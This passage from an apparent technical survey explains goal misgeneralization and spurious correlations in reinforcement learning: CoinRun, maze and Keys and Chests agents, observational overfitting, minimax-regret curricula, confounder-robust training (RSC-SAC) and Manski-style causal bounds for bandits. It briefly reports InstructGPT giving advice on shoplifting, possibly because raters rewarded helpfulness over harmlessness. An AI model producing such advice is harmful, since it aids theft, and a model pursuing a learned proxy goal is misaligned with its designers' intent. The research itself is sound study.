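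In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. In the test, it could go to a red line or a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to get there. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found two problems with interpreting this result as a preference for colour over shape.

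The first concerns visibility. The game shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it, which made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible. Most of the first 100 agents they trained there still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line.

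The second problem is that the agent receives colour as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and a yellow object is bright in both the red and the green grid. An agent that learned to find the line in the green grid can't detect a red line there, so it goes to the gem. A green line looks the same in that grid as the yellow line from training, so the agent goes to the line. The reverse holds for an agent that learned to use the red grid. The random seed, which set an agent's starting weights and training levels, could change which grid it used.

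This explanation only partly fits the data. If it were complete, an agent's preference between a green and a red line should almost perfectly predict its preference between the gem and the red line, but the first preference accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second. In a further run of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. So the 89% doesn't establish a general preference for colour, and testing one trained agent may not reveal much about another trained in the same way.

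*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the same subject in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. The goal objects come in several colours and shapes, and one colour and two shapes appear only in testing. In these mazes, red, blue and green each use a single grid, which avoids the overlap that made yellow ambiguous.

The last of the 2022 games, Keys and Chests, rewards the agent only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. The keys help to cause the reward,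 so they aren't an incidental feature like the end of a CoinRun level, but the test changed how many of them were worth collecting.

### Background details that track progress

A generator can also mislead an agent through details that differ from level to level. In a benchmark based on the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the agent trains on 47 levels and earns reward for moving forward. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's choices. The maps highlighted the scoreboard, the timer, and clouds and textures in the background. The timer shows how far the agent has got because the game unfolds the same way each time, and the background scrolls backwards as the character moves forwards. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of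 5,000 points.

When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real. But if the training and test scores can be compared directly, the scoreboard explains only a small part of the gap between them.

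Song and colleagues call this failure observational overfitting. In their model, each level θ shows the same underlying state s in a different way:

observation = h( f(s), g_θ(s) )

The function f produces features that have the same meaning on every level, such as the character and the monsters, while g_θ produces features whose meaning changes with the level, such as the scenery. The function h combines the two sets of features.

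A linear version shows why training on one level can't separate them. Suppose the agent observes two lists of numbers, W_c·s and W_θ·s, and its best action is P·s for some fixed matrix P. Let it apply the weights c·P·W_cᵀ to the first list and (1 − c)·P·W_θᵀ to the second. Because W_cᵀW_c and W_θᵀW_θ both equal the identity matrix, the resulting action is

c·P·s + (1 − c)·P·s = P·s

for any value of c. The agent therefore performs perfectly on this level whether it relies on the first list, the second or both. On a new level θ′, the second term becomes (1 − c)·P·W_θᵀW_θ′·s, which generally isn't the right action unless c = 1. Song and colleagues show that in a one-step version of the problem, gradient descent, the usual training method, can't remove this second term.

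Training on more levels can remove this confounding. Any weights B on the second list must satisfy B·W_θ = B·W_θ′ for each pair of training levels, where W_θ maps the state to the second list in level θ, or the agent will act wrongly on at least one of them. In the main linear experiments, the state has 100 dimensions and the second list has 1,000 numbers, so each extra level adds about 100 constraints on each row of B. With random levels and perfect training, about eleven levels should leave B = 0 as the only solution.

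Armstrong and colleagues trained their standard CoinRun agent on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was at the end of every one, so no level penalised the agent for aiming for the end rather than the coin. More levels from the same generator help only if the relation between the misleading feature and the reward varies across levels.

The two failures also look different in tests. Song and colleagues trained a range of networks on 100 CoinRun levels. The networks averaged 9 or 10 points in training but only 2.5 to 6.5 on new levels. The coin still lay at the end of the new levels, so these networks had failed to learn how to get through unfamiliar terrain. For the same reason, this kind of test can't show whether an agent has learned to look for the coin.

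### A partner who is always right

Shah and colleagues describe an unintended failure. An agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in an order that the program draws at random for each episode. It receives a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a scripted bot that visits the spheres in the right order sometimes accompanies the agent, and the agent learns to follow the bot.

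In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although its observations included the penalties it had received.

The setup resembles CoinRun, since the partner was right whenever it was present. But it also involves confounding in the strict sense, because the hidden order determines both the partner's route and the agent's reward. The partner's route is a proxy, like the box's colour in Sokoban, and an agent that can't see the order has good reason to use the route as long as the partner is reliable.

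#### Cues in language models

Language models can also pick up an incidental feature. Shah and colleagues asked Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to evaluate sums such as x + y − 3 and to ask the user for any value it didn't know. They gave it ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns, so the answer always came after a question. The model handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when a sum had none, it still asked a question first, such as what the value of 6 was.

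This experiment isolates the cue well, because the failure appears exactly when the test removes the unknowns. However, the model learned from examples in its prompt, without reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from a reward.

A second example does involve training on human preferences, but it is harder to interpret. InstructGPT, a model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had trained mostly on harmless questions, for which being informative never conflicted with being harmless. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the model learned the behavior directly from their ratings.

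A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a language-model agent on the same tasks with the same rewards. An incidental cue would accompany success in one copy's training and appear at random in the other's. If only the first copy then followed the cue when it conflicted with the task, the pairing of cue and reward would have to be the cause.

### Varying what the generator holds fixed

The most direct remedy is to generate some levels in which the intended goal and the stand-in goal require different actions. Levels can vary in something other than the position of objects, such as episode length. In a small grid game by Shah and colleagues, the agent gains reward for collecting apples, loses reward when a monster catches it, and can collect shields that destroy monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around and learned to collect shields. In 200-step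 episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and missed apples as a result. Lengthening the training episodes to 100 steps gave it experience without monsters and fixed the problem.

It is hard to know what to vary. A designer who notices that the coin never moves can move it, but a generator also keeps many things fixed that nobody has noticed. Shah and colleagues point out that people often fail to include the relevant variety even in image classification. In one study they cite, software for recognising skin cancer was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler.

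Armstrong and colleagues also tried to resolve the ambiguity after training, using CoinRun. Their agent first explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward. An algorithm called ACE then compared images from these levels with images that had or hadn't led to reward in training. It produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person could look at a typical image for each and choose the coin. After 100,000 further steps of training on that candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. Without the person's choice, an agent that maximised the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42%.

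This agrees with the argument from Bayes' rule. The unrewarded levels could show that the coin is not always at the end of the level, but not which of the two the designer cared about, so a person had to supply that information. The result is promising but hard for others to check because ACE is proprietary. The paper also gives no score for an agent trained on randomly placed coins from the start, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 28% of coins a fully trained agent could have reached.

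Shah and colleagues discuss a more general version of this idea, in which a system keeps track of all the rules that fit its training and asks a person when those rules give different answers. They warn that the system may ask too often if it requires every rule to give the same answer.

### Teachers that amplify rare levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyses the case where a generator produces revealing levels too rarely for ordinary training to benefit from them. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than an amount C. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the stand-in goal is also optimal for the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of the target task.

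Theorem 1 concerns training that maximises average reward, with rewards scaled so that each level's total lies between 0 and 1. Real training stops short of the optimum, so suppose it finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, that policy may pursue the stand-in goal perfectly in the target task and fall short of the best true reward there by more than β·C. This is possible because a policy that always pursues the stand-in goal loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem doesn't imply that training will find this policy, because that also depends on the agent's inductive bias.

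Theorem 2 concerns training that minimises the largest regret on any level. If this training comes within ε of the best possible result, the policy's average reward is within ε of the maximum on every distribution of levels, including the target distribution. The proof relies on the agent seeing the whole level, which means that some policy is optimal on every level and has no regret. The smallest possible value of the largest regret is therefore zero, so a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every level.

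If the agent can't see everything, the guarantee weakens by the difference between the smallest achievable worst-case regret and the smallest achievable regret on the target distribution. In the fruit game, where the agent doesn't know which fruit is correct, these are about 2.31 and 2.10. The minimax regret policy loses exactly this difference, 0.21, compared with always eating the banana.

#### Mice in three mazes

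The experiments used three maze games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. The cheese usually lay in the top left corner in the first game, and on a dish that the agent could also see in the second. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with further runs at 0% and 100%.

With domain randomization, agents still pursued the stand-in goal in the corner game and in Keys and Chests unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing, while about 1% was enough in the dish game. Under the paper's settings, a run in the corner game covers about 1.6 million levels, so at a share of 1% an agent would have met around 16,000 levels with the cheese away from the corner and still not learned to look for it reliably. In CoinRun, by contrast, 2% made a large difference, so the necessary share depends heavily on the game.

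The regret-based teachers did better. An agent that heads for the corner earns little when the cheese is elsewhere, so levels with the cheese elsewhere have high regret, and the teacher keeps selecting them. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked at a share of 1%. ACCEL, a teacher that also makes small changes to stored levels, was the most robust when given the exact regret. It then worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

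In practice a teacher has to estimate regret, and the estimate can be wrong. In the experiments, it was the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level minus the reward it currently earned there. If the agent has never done well on a level, both numbers are low, so the level appears to offer nothing to learn. This seems to have happened in Keys and Chests, where an agent is unlikely to open several scarce chests by luck. With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse there than domain randomization.

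A teacher also can't amplify distinguishing levels that don't exist. When the generator produced none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. Someone must already have allowed for the necessary variation, even without knowing why it would matter. The reward must also be correct on these unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have overlooked something.

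The results are good evidence that regret-based teachers reduce goal misgeneralization, but the games were built to produce misgeneralization. In the dish game, the agent's observations included six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, which encouraged the agent to go for the dish.

Over-representing rare levels did harm in the fruit game and on icy roads, where the agent couldn't see the condition whose frequency had changed. The mouse can see where the cheese is, so by Jiang and colleagues' result on visible settings, changing how often the cheese lies away from the corner doesn't change the best policy.

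### When to randomise a feature

Placing the coin at random helps a CoinRun agent, whereas painting the box at random harms the agent in Li and colleagues' Sokoban game. Both changes break a link between something the agent sees and the reward, but only the second changes what an action earns given what the agent sees. Touching a coin in the middle of a level earns 10 no matter where the generator usually puts coins. Pushing a yellow box into the goal earns 10 in the target task but loses 5 on average once the colours are random, because the box's colour no longer matches the hidden variable that sets the reward.

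The rule is therefore to randomise a variable only if

P(later rewards | s, a)

remains the same as in the target task, for every observation s and action a that can occur in both. The coin's position passes the test for edits, because it affects the reward directly and the agent sees it. The box's colour fails.

The rule shows only that the change is safe. Randomising helps if features that always occur together in the generated tasks can occur separately in the target task. If every coin in the target task also lay at the end of its level, moving the coins in training would make the game harder to learn with no benefit.

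The rule also depends on what the agent can see. If the coin is off screen, the agent's best guess of its position depends on where coins usually are. Randomising coin positions changes that guess, so training should use the same mix of positions as the target task.

The partner in the sphere game combines the two problems. If every partner in training chose its route at random, the agent would learn to ignore partners, including experts, just as the Sokoban agent learns to ignore the colour. If every partner were an expert, the agent would again follow anti-experts. Shah and colleagues mention a proposal to train with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns which ones to follow. This could work because the agent can tell from its first few rewards and penalties whether a partner is reliable. Before then, it can't tell an expert from an anti-expert, and whether it should follow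 depends on how common each is in the target task.

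## Training against changes in a hidden common cause

Many of the corrections so far require the designer to know something about the target task, such as how often black ice occurs there. A designer who doesn't know this can instead train the agent for the worst case within some limit. In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) do this for hidden variables that correlate different parts of the state.

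In their main example, a self-driving car trains where traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Brightness and traffic go together because of human activity, which the car doesn't observe, and neither causes the other. If a special event fills the roads at night, a car that has learned to treat darkness as a sign of light traffic may drive dangerously. Choosing its own actions doesn't protect the car, because nothing it does in training can separate darkness from light traffic.

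### Adding the confounder to the decision process

Ding and colleagues call their model a state-confounded Markov decision process. The state s_t is a list of n features, and an episode lasts T steps. At each step, the environment draws a hidden value c_t from a distribution P_t^c, then draws each feature i of the next state from

P_t^i( · | s_t, a_t, c_t)

All the features depend on the same c_t, so they can be correlated even if none of them influences another. The reward r_t(s_t, a_t) lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on c_t.

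As long as the confounder's distribution stays the same, this is an ordinary MDP. The agent can average over c_t and ignore it. In the robust version, the distribution may change at every step to any P that satisfies

ρ(P, P_t^c) ≤ σ

where ρ is a measure of distance and σ is the radius the designer allows. With total variation as the distance, a radius of 0.2 lets up to 20% of the probability move from some values of the confounder to others. The value of a policy is its expected total reward under the worst allowed distributions:

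V^{π,σ}(s) = inf_P E[Σ_t r_t(s_t, a_t) | π, P, s_1 = s]

Ding and colleagues prove that some policy maximises this value from every state at once (Theorem 1).

Ordinary robust reinforcement learning also prepares for the worst case, but it changes the transitions without regard to what causes them. For each state and action separately, it allows any distribution of next states within a radius σ of the one in training. A small radius covers minor errors in the positions of other cars but not a jam at midnight. A radius large enough to cover the jam also allows many transitions that no hidden cause could produce, which makes the agent too cautious.

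### What the theorem establishes

Theorem 2 compares the two kinds of robust training when both measure distance by total variation and the confounder has two values. Let σ₁ be the radius for ordinary robust training and σ₂ the radius for the confounder. For any horizon T ≥ 2 and any σ₂ above 1/2 and up to 1, there exist problems and starting distributions φ for which

V^{σ₂}(π_conf; φ) − V^{σ₂}(π_ord; φ) ≥ T/8 for every σ₁ from 0 to 1

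Here π_conf is the best policy against changes in the confounder, and π_ord is the best policy under ordinary robust training. Both are evaluated under the worst confounder distribution within σ₂. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so T/8 is an eighth of the largest possible total. The result guarantees that such problems exist, but not that they are common or that driving is one of them.

The proof uses a state with two binary features, which both start at 0. The first action sets one feature and the confounder sets the other, after which neither changes. The agent earns a reward of 1 on the first step, and 1 on each later step if the two features match.

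| First action | Total reward if c = 0 | Total reward if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | T |

In training, c is always 0, so action 0 is best. Ordinary robust training also chooses action 0, because it considers the worst case for each action separately. If both actions can go wrong at the same time, hedging between them doesn't help. But a single value of c applies to both actions, so a value that makes action 0 fail makes action 1 succeed. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin is therefore guaranteed an average return of 1 + (T − 1)/2, whereas action 0 guarantees only 1 + (T − 1)(1 − σ₂).

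The gap between them is (T − 1)(σ₂ − 1/2), which is too small when σ₂ is close to 1/2. For example, when σ₂ = 0.6, the gap is 0.1(T − 1), which is less than T/8. The printed proof fails in this case because it sets the probability of c = 1 to 3/4, which the radius allows only if σ₂ is at least 3/4.

The theorem itself still seems correct. Suppose c = 1 in a quarter of training episodes instead of none. A radius above 1/2 then allows this share to rise to 3/4, so action 0 guarantees at most 1 + (T − 1)/4, while the coin toss guarantees the same as before. The gap is at least (T − 1)/4, which is never less than T/8. When σ₁ is 3/4 or more, the actions tie under ordinary robust training, but a tiny bonus for action 0 would break the tie.

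The example also shows that robustness can reduce reward. If c stays at 0, as in the original training environment, the coin toss earns about half as much as action 0 (50.5 instead of 100 when T = 100).

Two features of the example limit how far it applies to other problems. First, the ordinary method treats each action separately, which not all robust methods do. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes alternatives that use hidden factors shared by several transitions and lead to less cautious policies. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) uses the independence of a system's components to learn robust policies from less data.

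The second is that the agent must act before c has any visible effect, as in the game with the apple and the banana. The self-driving car, by contrast, can see both the darkness and the traffic, and has trouble because it has never practised driving in both at once.

### The practical algorithm

In the original example, c = 1 never occurs in training, so no amount of training data could show its effect. In practice, designers also usually don't know the confounder or the causal diagram. Ding and colleagues' algorithm, RSC-SAC, therefore approximates a change in the confounder by altering states the agent has already visited. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC).

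1. The agent acts in the training environment and stores each transition, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.
2. The algorithm takes a batch of stored transitions and selects a share β of them at random.
3. In each selected transition, it picks a feature i at random and replaces its value with the value from another state k in the batch. It chooses the k with the largest ratio

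   (s_t^i − s_k^i)² / Σ_{j≠i} (s_t^j − s_k^j)²

   so that the two states differ a lot in feature i but little in everything else.
4. A learned model predicts the reward and next state that the original action would produce from the altered state. These predictions replace the recorded outcome.
5. The agent updates its policy with SAC on the mixture of real and altered transitions.

Suppose the algorithm is replacing the brightness in a state with a brightness of 1 and a traffic density of 0.9. For each candidate state, it divides the squared difference in brightness by the squared difference in traffic density. A quiet night with a brightness of 0 and a traffic density of 0.1 has a ratio of 1/0.64, or about 1.6. A busy dusk with a brightness of 0.4 and a traffic density of 0.7 has a ratio of 0.36/0.04, or 9. The algorithm therefore uses the brightness from the dusk, which gives a fairly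 dark road with heavy traffic. It tends to take values from states that already depart somewhat from the usual pattern.

#### The learned causal graph

The model in step 4 includes a table of ones and zeros that determines which features of the state and action it may use to predict each feature of the next state and the reward. The model learns this table along with its other weights, and a penalty discourages unnecessary connections.

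The restriction matters because an altered state can combine values that never occurred together in training, so a model that uses every feature has to predict from inputs unlike its training data. If the model predicts a cube's position only from the cube's previous position and the robot's movement, the colour doesn't affect the prediction. In a task where a robot lifts a cube, Ding and colleagues found that the model without the graph mixed up the colours as intended but produced unrealistic positions, while the model with the graph kept the positions realistic.

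A penalty on connections limits how many features the model uses, but doesn't ensure that it uses the right ones. *Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) demonstrates this with a synthetic system in which a hidden context correlates irrelevant variables with the agent's action. One model had to identify the single variable that each action affects directly. When the test reversed the correlation, the model chose an irrelevant variable every time. After training on pairs of simulator runs that started from the same state but used different actions, it chose correctly in 99.95% of cases. However, this version also had a different setting for how sharply the model chooses. The penalty was enough in the lifting task, perhaps because colour reveals only which half of the table the cube is on, so the model still needs the cube's position.

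#### The missing worst case

RSC-SAC trains on randomly altered states, which is closer to randomising features than to worst-case training. It never searches for the worst distribution of the confounder and has no radius σ, so Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee anything about it. The evidence for the algorithm comes from experiments.

### Eight driving and manipulation tasks

Ding and colleagues built four driving tasks in the Carla simulator and four robot-arm tasks in the Robosuite simulator. Each task has a pattern that holds throughout training and is reversed in the shifted test. A score of 1 equals the reward that plain SAC earns in the unshifted environment.

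| Task | What holds in training | SAC, shifted | Best other baseline, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, unshifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Many cars by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | The other driver always accelerates | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| CarType | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
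| Lift | Green cubes on the left, red on the right | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Wipe | The slant of the dirt matches the cube's side | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Door | Near doors have low handles, far doors high ones | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

The next table gives each method's average over the eight tasks, with equal weight for each task.

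| Method | Approach | Unshifted | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No protection | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| RMDP-G | Adds Gaussian noise to states | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| RMDP-U | Adds uniform noise to states | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| ATLA | Trains against an adversary that alters states | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| DBC | Learns features meant to ignore irrelevant detail | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Active | Seeks out uncertain transitions | 0.99 | 0.38 |
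| MoCoDA | Recombines parts of different transitions | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| RSC-SAC | Alters features and predicts what follows | 0.98 | 0.91 |

RSC-SAC had the highest score in every shifted task and lost little in the unshifted ones. The methods designed to handle noise or an adversary did no better than plain SAC on average, and much worse in some tasks. In Crossing, for example, RMDP-G scored 0.47 and SAC scored 0.81. These results are consistent with the argument that protection against small disturbances doesn't help when a hidden cause changes.

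In most of the tasks, the shifted test consists of combinations that never occurred in training, such as heavy traffic in the evening. The results therefore mainly show whether an agent can handle new combinations of familiar features, and are weaker evidence about changes in how often familiar conditions occur. Ding and colleagues also designed the tasks themselves, and the states are short lists of features, 24 in Brightness and 12 in the other driving tasks, which suit an algorithm that exchanges one feature at a time.

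#### Which parts of the algorithm help

Ding and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. The scores for two of the shifted driving tasks were:

| Version | Behavior | Crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Full RSC-SAC | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Without the causal graph | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Without predicted outcomes | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Without altered states | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Plain SAC | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Every part of the algorithm contributes, but the version without altered states, which doesn't imitate any change in the confounder, keeps about 60% of the full algorithm's improvement over SAC in Behavior and 65% in Crossing. Much of the benefit in these two tasks therefore seems to come from training on the predictions of a sparse model, which the theory of worst-case confounders doesn't explain.

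Ding and colleagues tested sparsity alone by adding a sparsity penalty to the policy and value networks of plain SAC. This helped in tasks where one of the correlated features, such as the cube's colour, was irrelevant, but not in tasks such as Stack, where the robot must attend to both the cube and the plate.

The share of altered transitions, β, controls the trade-off between performance in the training environment and in the shifted one. The agent did well in both when β was between 20% and 70%. At 1%, it behaved like plain SAC and had no protection against the shift. Above 80%, it did badly even in the training environment.

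### Where the assumptions fail

The reward can't depend directly on the confounder. This rules out the Sokoban game with the coloured box. If the colour no longer matched the hidden variable in the target task, a model trained on the original game would still predict a reward of 10 for pushing a yellow box.

The environment also draws a new value for the confounder at each step. Many hidden conditions, such as an icy road, last for a whole episode. Ding and colleagues contrast their model with contextual MDPs, which keep a hidden condition fixed throughout an episode. The policy they train takes only the current state as input, so it can't use earlier steps to infer a lasting condition.

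Altering a feature can also break a real causal link. If a car's speed determines how far it moves, a state that combines one car's speed with another's recent movement may be physically impossible. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that this sometimes lowers performance. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2024) found the same problem in an earlier method that recombines recorded experience. Because of spurious correlations, the earlier method's model underestimated how much the action influenced even the agent, and the method then generated impossible transitions that hurt performance.

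### Images and learned representations

Exchanging single features makes little sense for images, since one pixel has no meaning of its own. Giving the agent a list of the objects in an image avoids this problem but doesn't remove the correlations between objects. In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to rely on the paddle. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that these agents do worse if the opponent is hidden, and that describing the game as objects leaves the correlation intact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents with object-based inputs on simplified Atari games. These agents coped better with visual changes but still relied on shortcuts when the rules of the game changed.

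Other methods try to separate correlated features within a learned representation. *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did this for control tasks in which an object's colour was correlated with properties that affect how it moves. More recent work applies similar ideas to larger models but does not optimise a policy for the worst distribution of a confounder.

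*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts with a world model, a network that predicts future video frames so that an agent can plan. It divides the model's internal description of each frame into four groups, according to whether the agent can control the content and whether the content matters for the reward. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, this division raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.307 on six tasks with a changed background, object or maze layout. In four entirely new environments, the agent did not do meaningfully better than random with or without the division. The method doesn't model a hidden confounder. If a background always accompanied the reward in training, it would help to predict the reward and could end up in one of the groups meant for reward-relevant content.

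Resani and Shi address the correlation more directly. They save a simulator's complete state and run the simulator forward from there twice, once with the agent's action and once with a reference action, usually doing nothing. Everything else is the same in both runs, so any difference between them is an effect of the action. They then train a world model to predict this difference. In robot simulations with image inputs, its predictions of what actions do depended 66% less on irrelevant context than those of a model trained on the same runs without comparing them. When the physics changed, its error in predicting the effects was about 20% lower. The method requires a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. It improves the agent's predictions but does not directly train a robust policy.

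Robots that learn by imitating demonstrations have the same problem. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. Its method predicts future states in a form meant to exclude incidental visual detail, and its performance dropped less than that of comparable methods when the camera, lighting or background changed.

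*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a test in which a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf. The robot should pull vertically if another book lies on top and horizontally otherwise, but in the demonstrations a white background usually accompanied the horizontal pull. When the test background was white, the robot often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded in 44% of attempts. The researchers used a method called Cupid to identify the demonstrations responsible for the failures. After they rebalanced the training data accordingly, the success rate rose to 84%.

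## Reusing data recorded by an actor who saw more than the learner

Recorded data are harder to reuse when the person or program that chose the actions responded to something the record leaves out. The record is then confounded, which can make a good action look bad or a bad one look good. In the bookshelf test, by contrast, the robot could see the white background that misled it.

In robotics, designers often collect data in a controlled setting, from an agent with better sensors than the robot will have once deployed (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026, *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*).

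### A log that ranks two repairs wrongly

Suppose a workshop repairs machines with either a full overhaul or a quick patch, and counts a repair as a success if the machine runs for the next month. One machine in five has grinding bearings. The technicians can hear the grinding, so they overhaul those machines and patch all the others. Their log records the repair and its outcome but not the sound.

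| Repair | Success, grinding machines | Success, quiet machines | Success in the log | Success if every machine got this repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 30% | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| Patch | 10% | 50% | 50% | 42% |

An overhaul is the better repair for both kinds of machine, but it looks worse in the log because the technicians overhauled only the machines that were hardest to fix. A learner that can't hear the grinding and chooses repairs by their success rates in the log will patch every machine and succeed 42% of the time. It would have succeeded 78% of the time by overhauling them all.

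Confounding can also exaggerate a real difference. If the technicians had saved the overhauls for quiet machines, the log would show a 90% success rate for overhauls and 10% for patches. The ranking would be right, but the gap would be more than twice the real one.

### What the log can still establish

The learner needs P(y | do(x)), the chance of success y if it chooses repair x for every machine. For overhauls, this is the share of machines that the technicians overhauled successfully, which is 0.2 · 0.3, or 6%, plus the share that they patched but an overhaul would have fixed. The learner can't compute the second share from the log, but it must be between 0 and 80%, because the technicians patched 80% of the machines. Overhauling every machine would therefore succeed between 6% and 86% of the time.

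The same reasoning works for any action x and any outcome that is either y or its opposite, y′. The unknown part lies between 0 and 1 − P(x), so

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

Since P(x) = P(x, y) + P(x, y′), the upper limit equals 1 − P(x, y′). The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. They assume only that the learner's task has the same mix of cases as the log, and require no causal diagram or assumption about the hidden variable.

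| Repair | Share of the log | Lower bound | True success rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 20% | 6% | 78% | 86% |
| Patch | 80% | 40% | 42% | 60% |

The distance between the bounds is 1 − P(x), the share of cases in which the actor did something else, so the bounds are wide for rarely taken actions. If an action makes up 1% of the log, they are 99 percentage points apart, however many entries the log has. They would be just as wide if the technicians had chosen actions at random with the same probabilities, although the right answer could then be calculated directly from the log.

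In the workshop the two intervals overlap, so the log alone can't settle which repair is better. This is true of every such log. To rule out action x in favour of action z, the upper bound for x would have to be below the lower bound for z:

1 − P(x, y′) < P(z, y)

This requires P(x, y′) and P(z, y) to add up to more than 1. But P(x, y′) is the share of log entries where x failed, and P(z, y) is the share where z succeeded. No entry is in both groups, so the sum can't exceed 1. A purely observational log from one environment can therefore put an upper bound on an action's value, but it can never rule the action out.

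### How a bandit learner uses the bounds

In a bandit problem, the learner chooses repeatedly from the same set of actions, and there are no changing states. A standard method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each action an index, which is its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest index. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017) proposed clipping the index of each action x to its causal bounds, with lower bound ℓ_x and upper bound u_x. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) uses the same approach.

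1. Compute the bounds for every action from the recorded data.
2. Discard any action whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound.
3. In each round t, compute the index U_x(t) = average reward + √(2 ln t / N_x), where N_x is how often the learner has taken x.
4. Replace the index by min{max{U_x(t), ℓ_x}, u_x}, so that it stays between the bounds.
5. Take the action with the highest clipped index.

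An ordinary UCB learner tries every action at the start because an untried action has an infinite index. In the workshop, clipping sets the starting index to 0.86 for overhauls and 0.60 for patches. The learner therefore overhauls first, and patches a machine only if a run of unlucky outcomes lowers the overhaul index below 0.60.

Park and Lee's analysis shows that if an action's upper bound is below the true reward of the best action, as 60% is below 78% here, a learner using the bounds takes that action fewer than two times on average, no matter how long it runs. Without the bounds, the corresponding limit over 50,000 machines is about 670 patches. Both figures are for the worst case, and a UCB learner would probably need fewer.

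The bounds are less useful in the clinic from the first section, where the records also rank the treatments wrongly. The bounds place treatment 1's cure rate between 30% and 50%, and treatment 0's between 0% and 80%. Treatment 0's true cure rate is 40%. Treatment 1's upper bound is higher than that, so the learner has to keep testing treatment 1. The upper bound would rule it out only if treatment 1 cured fewer than 20% of patients instead of 30%.

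### Sequences of actions

Bareinboim and colleagues call this use of the records causal offline-to-online learning. The learner first learns what it can from the recorded data, then improves by acting itself. In a task with many steps, the hidden variable can affect the next state as well as the reward, so the learner needs bounds on both.

Juliani and colleagues obtain them from what they call the causal Bellman equation. An ordinary Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The causal version is

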